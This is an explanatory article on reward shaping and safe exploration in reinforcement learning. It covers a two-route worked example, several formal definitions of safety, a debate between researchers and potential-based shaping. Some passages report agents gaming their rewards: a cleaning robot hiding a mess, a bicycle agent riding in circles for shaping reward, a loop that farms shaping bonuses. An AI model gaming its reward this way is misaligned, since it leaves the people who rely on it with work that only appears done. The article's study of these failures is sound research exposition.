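# Reward shaping and safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning

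## How a reinforcement learning agent learns and where harm can occur

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, covers applications from games and classical control to robotics, drones, communication networks and the training of language models.

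Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task so that the learner finds good behaviour sooner. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the learner from doing harm while it tries things out. Reward shaping affects safe exploration because it changes which actions the learner tries, as well as how fast it improves. A learner that needs fewer attempts may also have fewer accidents, depending on which harms one counts and when one counts them.

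### States, actions and returns

Researchers call the learner the agent, and they call everything it acts on the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is always a single number. For a robot arm, the state might be joint angles and velocities, and the actions might be voltages sent to the motors. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to an ending such as a finished game or a crash, after which the environment resets.

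The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or it can give each action a probability. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step, with γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value. When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected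 return, so an optimal policy can still do a great deal of damage if the reward does not account for it.

### The two-route example

A very small task shows this. An agent must choose between two routes to a goal. The short route takes 2 steps, but on the second step the agent falls into a hazard with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The long route takes 5 steps and always reaches the goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including a fall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

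Each route's value at the fork is its expected reward, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for every step before the last. The last step of the short route gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9. One step comes before it, so the route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The last step of the long route always gives a reward of 1, but four steps come before it, so the route is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The risky short route is therefore optimal, and an agent that has learned this task perfectly will fall in one episode out of ten on average.

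The two figures are examples of action values, or Q-values, usually written Q(s, a). A Q-value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, in this case the best one. An agent with correct Q-values doesn't need a map or a plan, because it can simply choose the available action with the highest Q-value.

The chance of falling would have to exceed 27% before the long route had the higher expected return, because only then does 0.9 × (1 − p) drop below 0.656. This is partly because a fall carries no penalty beyond the missed goal reward. The rest is due to discounting, since three extra steps shrink the goal reward by 27%, while the hazard shrinks it by only 10%. If the designer raises γ above roughly 0.965, the safe route has the higher expected return. So a parameter that designers adopt partly for mathematical convenience determines, in this task,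 whether the agent takes a physical risk. Later sections keep the fork and the two routes but change the rewards and the rules.

### Learning by trial

At the outset the agent has neither 0.81 nor 0.656. It has to estimate them from experience, and one widely used method, Q-learning, does so with a correction after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

s′ is the state the agent lands in, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one that uses the reward the agent has just received. These updates spread value backwards. If all estimates start at zero, the first trip along the long route that reaches the goal raises only the value of the last step. The next trip also raises the value of the step before it,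 and choosing the long route at the fork gains value only on the fifth trip. Choosing the short route can gain value on the second trip.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate could get stuck. If it reached the goal by the long route first, it would keep taking that route and never learn the value of the other one. So it has to explore by sometimes taking actions with lower estimates. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action on a small fraction ε of steps and the action with the highest estimate on the rest.

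Exploration also puts the agent in danger. In the two-route example, the agent can learn about the hazard only by falling into it. After twenty trips along the short route, there is still a 12% chance that it has not fallen, in which case it would estimate the route's value at about 0.9 instead of 0.81. A hundred trips give a usable estimate, but the agent will fall about ten times in making them.

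A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a fork in a road, but it doesn't work for camera images, where the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. A neural network replaces the table. It takes the state as input and outputs Q-values or action probabilities, and training adjusts its internal weights. This lets the agent generalise, since an experience in one state also changes the output for similar states it has never visited. Generalisation also creates safety risks, because an update after one episode can change behaviour in very different states, and the output for an unfamiliar state is an extrapolation that may be badly wrong. The proofs that tabular methods converge to the right values do not automatically apply to neural networks, and Bista lists assuming that they do as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

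### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward in the two-route example is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only on finishing the task. Sparse rewards specify the goal without restricting how the agent reaches it. However, an agent that has never reached the goal has nothing to learn from. Every attempt returns 0, so every correction in the formula above is 0, and the agent is no better at finding the goal in the hundredth episode than in the first.

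This problem gets worse as the task gets longer. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion.

Designers therefore make the signal dense by adding rewards along the way. A walking robot might receive a small reward on each step in proportion to its forward motion, long before it can cross a room. The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, he first used the term in an article called "How to Teach Animals".

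Intermediate rewards usually come from a person who already knows roughly what a good solution looks like. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes existing shaping methods as either needing this outside knowledge or failing where rewards are extremely sparse, and it proposes combining a learned shaping reward with exploration bonuses. The outside knowledge can also be wrong. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The central question of shaping theory is whether a designer can add rewards without changing which behavior is optimal.

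### Three places to look for harm

The behavior that the reward makes optimal can differ from what the agent does while learning, and both can differ from what the finished policy does in use, after its developers have frozen the weights to end learning. Training safety concerns harm during learning, and deployment safety concerns harm caused by the frozen policy. Neither kind of harm can be determined from the reward alone.

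In cliff walking, a classic textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid from start to goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the task with these rewards and a 10% rate of random moves. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random moves repeatedly take it over. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, so the risk of a stray step lowers its value estimates near the edge. It learns a longer path further from the cliff and collects more reward per episode than Q-learning during training.

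Once both agents stop learning and making random moves, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge without falling, because every move in this grid has a certain result. It reaches the goal in fewer steps than the other agent, so its final policy is better even though it fell more often during training. The two algorithms therefore rank differently depending on whether they are compared by training falls or by final policy.

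Much of the current interest in the subject goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning and sorts them by what went wrong. It illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems arise from a wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), or it covers a mess so that no mess is visible (reward hacking). A third, scalable oversight, arises when the designer can judge the robot's behaviour correctly but it is impractical to do so often. The other two can occur even with a correct objective. Safe exploration concerns harm during learning. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns conditions that differ from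 those of training. For example, habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The two-route agent has a wrong objective in this sense if its designer cares about falls. The mop example is different because a designer could attach an enormous penalty to putting a wet mop in a socket and still lose the first robot. An agent with no prior knowledge discovers a penalty by incurring it, so a better reward can correct the optimal policy without preventing early accidents.

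Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy do nothing to avoid danger. They suspect that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may get into more dangerous situations than one that acts at random. Engineers often add safeguards by hand. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides the policy and makes it climb whenever it is too close to the ground. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for safe exploration, gives the example of a factory arm that flails at the start of training and could hit someone. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm when a person approaches, can prevent this. Such measures work where the possible accidents are few and the designers know them all beforehand, conditions that a power grid or a search-and-rescue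 mission is unlikely to meet.

Researchers disagree about exactly what conditions a learning agent must meet to count as safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry behind the problem, in which an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must be safe in every episode, including the early ones.

### What simulation hides

Most agents have never had to meet that standard, because they learn in simulators. When a simulated car hits a wall, the crash wastes a fraction of a second of computing time and the episode resets. If one method crashes a thousand times on its way to a good policy and another crashes a million times, a comparison of the finished policies does not show the difference. Ignoring crashes is sensible for an agent that will only ever learn in simulation, and simulation is the easiest safety measure available. As a result,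 however, much of the evidence on learning speed contains no information about training safety, because researchers had no reason to count the crashes.

The count starts to matter when an agent learns in the real world. Amodei and colleagues think some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. They suggest that agents should learn about danger in simulation and explore more cautiously outside it. Wendl and colleagues also start from the need for agents to keep learning and adapting after they leave controlled environments.

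Training in simulation does not guarantee that a policy will be safe in deployment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists several reasons a trained policy can fail in new situations: the agent explored too little or too narrowly, its actions have different effects than they did in training, or the states it encounters in deployment differ from those in training. Some states are so rare that an agent will hardly encounter them in training, and visiting them all may be infeasible.

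Suppose that, in the two-route example, the chance of a fall on the short route is 0.1 in the simulator but 0.3 in reality. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, less than the 0.656 of the long one, so the agent's choice is wrong even by the reward it was trained on. A frozen policy cannot correct the mistake, so the agent keeps taking the short route and falls three times as often as its developers expect.

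## What it means for a learning agent to be safe

Whether the two-route agent is safe depends on how safety is defined, even if the designer knows the exact chance of a fall. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. This definition does not specify the constraints. Some researchers put them on the states an agent may enter, others on the amount of harm it may do, and others on the return itself.

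### Staying out of unsafe states

Under the most direct definition, a person labels some states unsafe, and the agent is safe if it never enters any of them. In the two-route example, the hazard is labeled unsafe, so an agent that always takes the long route is safe, but one that takes the short route once in a thousand episodes is not.

An agent can lose any guaranteed way to avoid damage before the damage happens, so labeling only the states where damage happens is not enough. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), which comes from work on industrial plants, calls a transition fatal if its reward is below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one action risks a fatal transition or a supercritical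 state. All other states are safe.

Their test case was a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it also causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. When the fuel level is above half, the humming grows at every step, and the controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05 at a time. A turbine that reaches a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming level of 4 earns a reward of about 3, which is more than twice the average reward of the best policy and well above the fatal threshold of −1. Yet the state is supercritical, because the reward drops below the threshold within two steps whatever the controller does.

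These definitions do not fit the two-route example as it stands, because a fall and an ordinary step both have a reward of 0, so no threshold can separate them. They do fit if the designer gives falls a negative reward. Then, if the agent cannot turn back halfway along the short route, the halfway point is supercritical, which makes the fork critical. If it can turn back, the halfway point is only critical and the fork is safe. Hans and colleagues require exploration to start in a safe state, so an agent may start learning at this fork only if it can turn back at the halfway point.

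An agent also needs to know something about its surroundings before it can explore safely. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes safe exploration as staying inside a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs whose possible next states all satisfy the constraint and all offer another action inside the zone. A next state counts as possible if the agent cannot rule it out from what it currently knows, however unlikely that state is. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible without some prior knowledge to define the first zone.

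An agent that stands still at the fork forever satisfies a complete ban, and where every route carries some risk, no agent that takes one can satisfy it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by defining a safe policy as one that, from every state, has the lowest probability of ending in an unsafe state among all policies that are certain to end somewhere. Standing still forever doesn't qualify because it never ends. If the long route had a 2% chance of a fall, an agent that always took it would still be safe.

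However, this definition sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. If the long route had a 40% chance of a fall and the short route 50%, an agent that took the long route would count as safe. The definition also ignores how well the agent performs the task. If a detour of 5,000 steps lowered the risk from 2% to 1.99%, a safe agent would have to take it.

### Limits on cost

Many researchers instead tolerate some harm and limit the amount. They define a cost that is separate from the reward, for example 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

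maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is a limit that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

Suppose that d is 0.05 falls per episode. An agent that takes the short route with probability q has 0.1q expected falls, so q can be at most 0.5. The short route has the higher return, so the best permitted policy picks each route with probability 0.5 at the fork. This is an odd result for a safety rule, because the agent still runs the full 10% risk whenever it takes the short route, however often it takes the long route in other episodes.

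Limiting the expected cost of the agent's next action to at most d in every state removes this loophole. Halfway along the short route, the next action has an expected cost of 0.1, however unlikely the agent was to get there. A limit of 0.05 in every state the agent can reach therefore rules out the short route entirely.

A limit at every time step is weaker, though it sounds equivalent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, one of which limits the expected cost at each time step, averaged over all the states the agent might be in at that time. On the second step, the coin-tossing agent is on the long route half the time. Its expected cost at that step is 0.05, which is within the limit.

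Another option is to limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. In the two-route example, this is the same as limiting the expected number of falls, because a fall ends the episode. The two limits differ when costs can accumulate within an episode. Suppose one robot enters a hot area in 1% of its episodes and stays for 100 steps, while another enters in 50% of its episodes and crosses the edge in a single step. At a cost of 1 per step in the area, their expected costs per episode are 1 and 0.5. An expected-cost limit of 0.6 excludes only the first robot, while a 5% limit on the probability of entering excludes only the second.

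An expected-cost limit can guarantee a probability limit. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 keeps the probability below 5%. Wachi and colleagues prove this and call the stricter expected-cost limit a conservative approximation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a limit on a suitable cost can imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it. They argue that many robotics requirements, such as a maximum chance of collision per episode, are naturally expressed as probabilities.

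A designer who worries mainly about the worst episodes can limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen fraction of episodes with the highest costs. For the coin-tossing agent, the worst 5% of episodes are all falls, so their average cost is 1. To reduce that average to 0.5, the agent could take the short route at most a quarter of the time.

The strictest formulations require the total cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this constraint can be turned into a limit on the cost of each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. For example, without discounting, an agent with a budget of 3 that has already incurred a cost of 2 may incur at most 1 on its next step. Even this constraint guarantees little if the budget is too large. In the two-route example, a budget of 1 allows every policy, because no episode can contain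 more than one fall.

### Being able to go back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can recover, not by counting harm. The paper compares a safe agent to a skier who avoids slopes leading into a valley with no lift back up. Most exploration methods with strong guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that crashes may not be able to fly again.

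Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when someone stops the agent at a time T, some return policy gets it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Suppose the agent in the two-route example can walk both routes in either direction, including back from the goal, but cannot climb out of the hazard. If it always takes the short route and someone recalls it at the end, it gets home with probability 0.9 by walking back along the long route, so its policy is safe at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.95.

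Under this definition, the agent must know how to get back, not just that a way back exists in every environment it considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that is sure it can return from some state but doesn't know which of two actions leads back. Going there is unsafe because the wrong action could be irreversible. Planning with average probabilities isn't enough either. If a door is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently open, the average is a door that opens on half of all attempts. An agent that planned with this average would expect to get through eventually by pushing repeatedly, but it would have a 50% chance of never getting out.

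Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies rather than states, because repeated visits can turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. In the two-route example, one trip along the short route carries a 10% risk and seven trips carry a 52% risk, so labelling the route safe or unsafe would hide this difference. Under this definition, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute but may exclude some safe exploration.

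Ray and colleagues object that reversibility excludes good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. If reaching the goal permanently ends the two-route episode, the agent cannot return, so both routes fail the test. Similarly, a delivery robot may be unable to take back a parcel it has handed over, even though delivering it was the task. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant in many other cases. Reversibility can also be too permissive, since a robot that knocks someone over may still be able to return to its charging station. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the ability to return with a separate safety constraint. Its simulated rover explores an unknown map by trying only actions already determined to be safe, and it must keep a way back.

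### Safety as a property of the return

Other definitions require no label or cost because they depend only on the return. The worst-case criterion selects the policy whose worst possible return is highest. In an example by Matthias Heger that García and Fernández use, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310, before a later reward that is identical for both. The first can return as little as 44, while the second always returns 310, so the worst-case criterion selects the second. In the two-route example it selects the long route, even if a fall happens only once in a billion trips. García and Fernández report that a learning algorithm based on this criterion was extremely pessimistic in a cliff-walking task with random outcomes.

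Low variance is a milder requirement, common in finance, where investors weigh expected profit against how much profits fluctuate. The long route always returns 0.656, so its variance is zero. The short route returns either 0.9 or 0, with a variance of 0.073. Low variance and physical safety both favour the long route here, but only by coincidence, since an agent that entered the hazard in every episode would also have a variance of zero.

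The table below compares three policies in the version of the example where the agent can walk in both directions. Each definition of safety limits the value in a different row, so the coin-toss policy can satisfy one definition and violate another.

| Property | Always long | Coin toss | Always short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected return | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.810 |
| Expected falls per episode | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
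| Highest expected cost in any state reached | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of getting home after the trip | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Variance of the return | 0 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

The coin toss satisfies a limit of 0.05 falls on average, a required 95% chance of getting home, and a variance limit of 0.05, but not the same limit on falls applied in every state.

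Under another definition, learning is safe if the expected return never decreases from one policy to the next. This definition cannot appear in the table because it concerns how policies change. An agent that starts on the long route and gradually shifts to the short one meets the condition because its expected return rises from 0.656 to 0.81, even though its expected falls rise from none to one in ten episodes. An agent that shifts the other way falls less and less often, but its learning counts as unsafe. Ray and colleagues reject all definitions based only on a fixed reward because they do not separate how well an agent does its task from how safely it does it.

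### During learning or only afterwards

Each of these conditions, except steadily improving return, could apply only to the final policy or to every policy during training. If an agent makes a hundred trial trips along the short route before settling on the long one, its final policy meets every limit in the table, but the agent violates a ban on falls during training.

Wachi and colleagues find that methods that limit total cost usually aim for safety once learning has converged, whereas methods that set strict limits at each step usually aim for it during training too. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability 1 even during training. According to Yang and colleagues, the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general is that every intermediate policy must be safe, not just the last one.

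### Agreement with human preferences

A broader view is that an agent is safe if it acts as people want it to. This covers harms that nobody thought to label, but it requires finding out what people want, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough for that. Most people would probably rank a quick arrival above a slow one, and a slow arrival above a fall. Someone with this ranking could prefer either route, depending on how much worse they consider a fall.

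*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends two checks on a reward function. If people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward function should rank them the same way. It should also match people's tolerance for risk, which designers can test by finding the point at which two options are equally good. Under the two-route agent's current rewards, the routes are equally good when the chance of a fall is 27%. If its owner would be indifferent at 1%, a fall would need a return of about −23.5 instead of 0 to match the owner's view.

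People other than the owner also have an interest in how a self-driving car behaves. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and local residents, and the weight each deserves may vary from place to place. A definition of safety based on preferences therefore needs a rule for combining different people's preferences, whereas a ban on entering the hazard does not.

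### What "safe" means in reward shaping

In the literature on reward shaping, Knox and colleagues explain, shaping is "safe" if the added rewards are guaranteed not to harm learning. The usual guarantee is policy invariance, which means that the task has the same optimal policies with and without the shaping rewards. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to injury or damage.

In the two-route example, shaping that is safe in this sense preserves the preference for the short route, so a fully trained agent still falls in one episode out of ten. If the shaping works well, the agent adopts that policy sooner. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for setting off on the long route. That route is then worth 0.856 and becomes optimal, so the trained agent never falls. This shaping is unsafe by the technical definition because it changes the optimal policy.

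The technical guarantee protects people when the original reward properly accounts for accidents, because shaping then cannot make a dangerous policy optimal. Knox and colleagues give an example of shaping without this protection, a reward function for self-driving cars that discourages lane changes, which could keep a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications on autonomous driving they reviewed used some form of reward shaping. Whether that shaping was "safe" in the technical sense depends on its effect on the optimal policy, not on the number of collisions.

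### Accidents and exploration across episodes

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed online about what "safe exploration" should mean. Hubinger argued that random exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is fairly easy to make safe on average. If the policy is safe without its random actions, the engineer only has to ensure that the environment is safe on average for an agent acting at random. When exploration is learned, the same policy both explores and pursues reward, so the two can no longer be separated in this way.

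Shah replied that machine learning researchers usually use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Epsilon-greedy fails this test because a random move can lead the agent into a trap. Shah thought Hubinger was worried about agents that try to deceive or hurt people as they explore, and considered that a nearly unrelated problem that needed a different name.

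Shah also thought that Hubinger had conflated two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm sends the agent to different parts of the environment over many episodes to find the reward, such as by having it try both routes over a hundred episodes. In within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information that it can use before the episode ends. For example, if the hazard moved to a different route each episode and a signpost showed where it was, the agent could walk over and read the signpost before choosing a route.

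Hubinger accepted this distinction but asked from whose viewpoint a mistake is accidental. To an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, which covers most of AI safety. If an accident is instead any behaviour that the training objective scores badly, then every failure to generalise would be an accident, and safe exploration would be the same problem as generalisation. Hubinger found it most sensible to judge accidents from the model's own viewpoint, but this applies only to a model that has goals and intentions. Such a model would avoid accidents by being good at achieving its goals, which Hubinger regarded as a matter of capability rather than safety.

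Hubinger's alternative is based on incentives. Within an episode, an agent can earn more reward by being careful and by collecting useful information, so ordinary training already encourages both. But designers have to add across-episode exploration deliberately, and it often reduces the reward in the episode where it happens. Hubinger concluded that current research on safe exploration is about reducing the reward lost to across-episode exploration, and proposed defining the field as "improving across-episode exploration".

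Shah replied that the remark about accidental mistakes described how the field uses the term and was not meant to defend that usage. Shah agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for very powerful AI systems, because it relies on the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. The definition still works for present purposes, since engineers who want to train a self-driving car without a single collision know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide training. Shah also could not see how Hubinger's proposal differed from preventing accidental mistakes, and asked for a situation that would count as one but not the other. Hubinger did not offer one, doubting that the concept of an "accidental mistake" was clear enough to do so.

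The two-route example seems to be such a situation. A fully trained agent takes the short route and falls. It was not exploring, and it made the right choice according to its reward but was unlucky. An engineer who wanted no falls would still call this an accident, and better exploration would not have prevented it. If the engineer had included falls in the objective, the two definitions would be much closer. Hubinger made a related point about constraints, which he considered part of the objective. On that view, constrained optimisation is partly a way to design rewards and only partly a way to explore safely.

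One commenter suggested setting aside the question of accidents and using regret, the total return an agent loses over all its episodes compared with the best possible policy. If a catastrophe would outweigh all other losses, an agent with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while still gathering information. Safe exploration would then need no separate definition, because it would have the same goal as learning in general.

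How well this works depends on the reward. With the original rewards, taking the long route adds 0.154 in regret per episode, and falling on the short route adds no expected regret. If a fall has a return of −23.5, each trip along the short route adds about 2.2 in expected regret, so a low-regret learner has to stop taking it quickly. Permanent damage is a further problem because many learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that no mistake is fatal. An algorithm that keeps exploring at random will eventually enter every trap it can reach. If a single fall destroyed the robot, the learner could not make up the loss in later episodes.

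Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, doubted that the distinction between exploration within episodes and exploration across them would last. Ray expected, with little confidence, that episode boundaries would become obsolete, since people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and "safe exploration" could refer to both. Ray also expected the line between accidents and other unwanted behaviour to blur. For example, the owner of a robot arm would want to prevent it from hitting a table, which is an accident, and from moving in a way that wears out its joints, which is not.

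Hubinger replied that, even without episodes, exploration that occurs because the training process rewards it would still be distinct from exploration that occurs although the training process does not reward it. Hubinger suggested calling these inner and outer exploration.

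## Rewards for progress towards the goal

The obvious way to make a sparse reward denser is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while it rode towards the target and lost nothing while it rode away.

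Klassen shows the same fault in a task small enough to check by hand. An agent moves along a row of states, receiving −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 in total, while a step back still gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back again. Without discounting, it can repeat this forever and collect more than the goal reward, even if that reward were much larger than 100.

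Researchers training self-driving cars often reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Of 19 publications, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and they found 2 more that arguably did. Some of the rewards encouraged cars to overtake, others to stay near the centre of the lane or to steer straight at all times. They looked closely at 8 of the 13 papers and found that none separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the optimal policy. Only two of the 8 acknowledged using shaping. One of those two reported that its cars missed the best trajectories partly because they always tried to return to the middle of the track.

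When a paper mixes the two kinds of reward, its collisions are hard to interpret, because the agent may not have finished learning or may have learned a bad reward well. Knox and colleagues found good reason to suspect the rewards. Of the 9 reward functions for which they could calculate returns, 7 gave a higher return to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to a car that stayed parked. They also calculated how many times per kilometre a car could crash before staying parked earned a higher return. For all 9, that rate was higher than their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of the 9 came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

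Knox and colleagues point out that a designer may see shaping speed up training without noticing that it has also lowered the best performance the agent can reach.

### Potential-based shaping

Circling paid off for the bicycle agent because progress earned a reward and losing that progress cost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping rewards that charge the agent for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

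F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof takes only a few lines. Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The first step earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second earns γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to every later state except the last, and the sum collapses like a telescope to

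γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices do not affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), one of several later papers to use this argument, stresses that it holds whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, so the designer does not need to know them.

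For the same reason, no policy can raise its total by going round a loop, although some steps in the loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. In Klassen's row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtract 3 from the reward for a step back. Stepping forward and back again therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

In the two-route example, suppose the designer gives the goal and the hazard a potential of 0, the fork 0.5, and the halfway point of the short route 0.9. The four intermediate states on the long route get 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the first four steps of the long route. For the fifth, it receives the goal reward of 1 minus the 0.9 potential of the state it leaves, or 0.1. The discounted total is 0.156, exactly 0.5 below the original 0.656.

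On the short route, the agent earns 0.31 for the first step. For the second, it earns 0.1 if it reaches the goal and −0.9 if it falls, which averages to 0. The route's expected return is therefore 0.31, also exactly 0.5 below its original value of 0.81. The short route still leads by 0.154, so a fully trained agent still takes it.

Q-values shift in the same way. Klassen's slides go through a second proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values and rearranges the result into the same equation for the shaped task. It follows that

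Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays best. This identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy whose return was 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the action values no longer change by the same amount. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent then has to add the potential back to its Q-values to guarantee that the best action stays best.

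### What other shaping rewards can do

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the optimal policies in every task. Any other kind "may yield suboptimal policies" if the designer cannot assume anything more about the task. It changes the optimal policy in at least one task, though not necessarily the one at hand.

No potential function can produce a bonus of 0.1 for setting off on the long route if both endings have a potential of 0. In the two-route example, the short route remains optimal despite this bonus, because the long route's value rises only to 0.756, which is less than the short route's 0.81. If the chance of a fall were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the short route would be worth 0.72. It would still be optimal under the original reward, but the bonus would make the agent take the long route. A designer who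 knows that the chance of a fall is 0.1 can therefore use the bonus without changing the optimal policy, but one who does not know the chance cannot be sure of this. A potential-based reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged in both cases.

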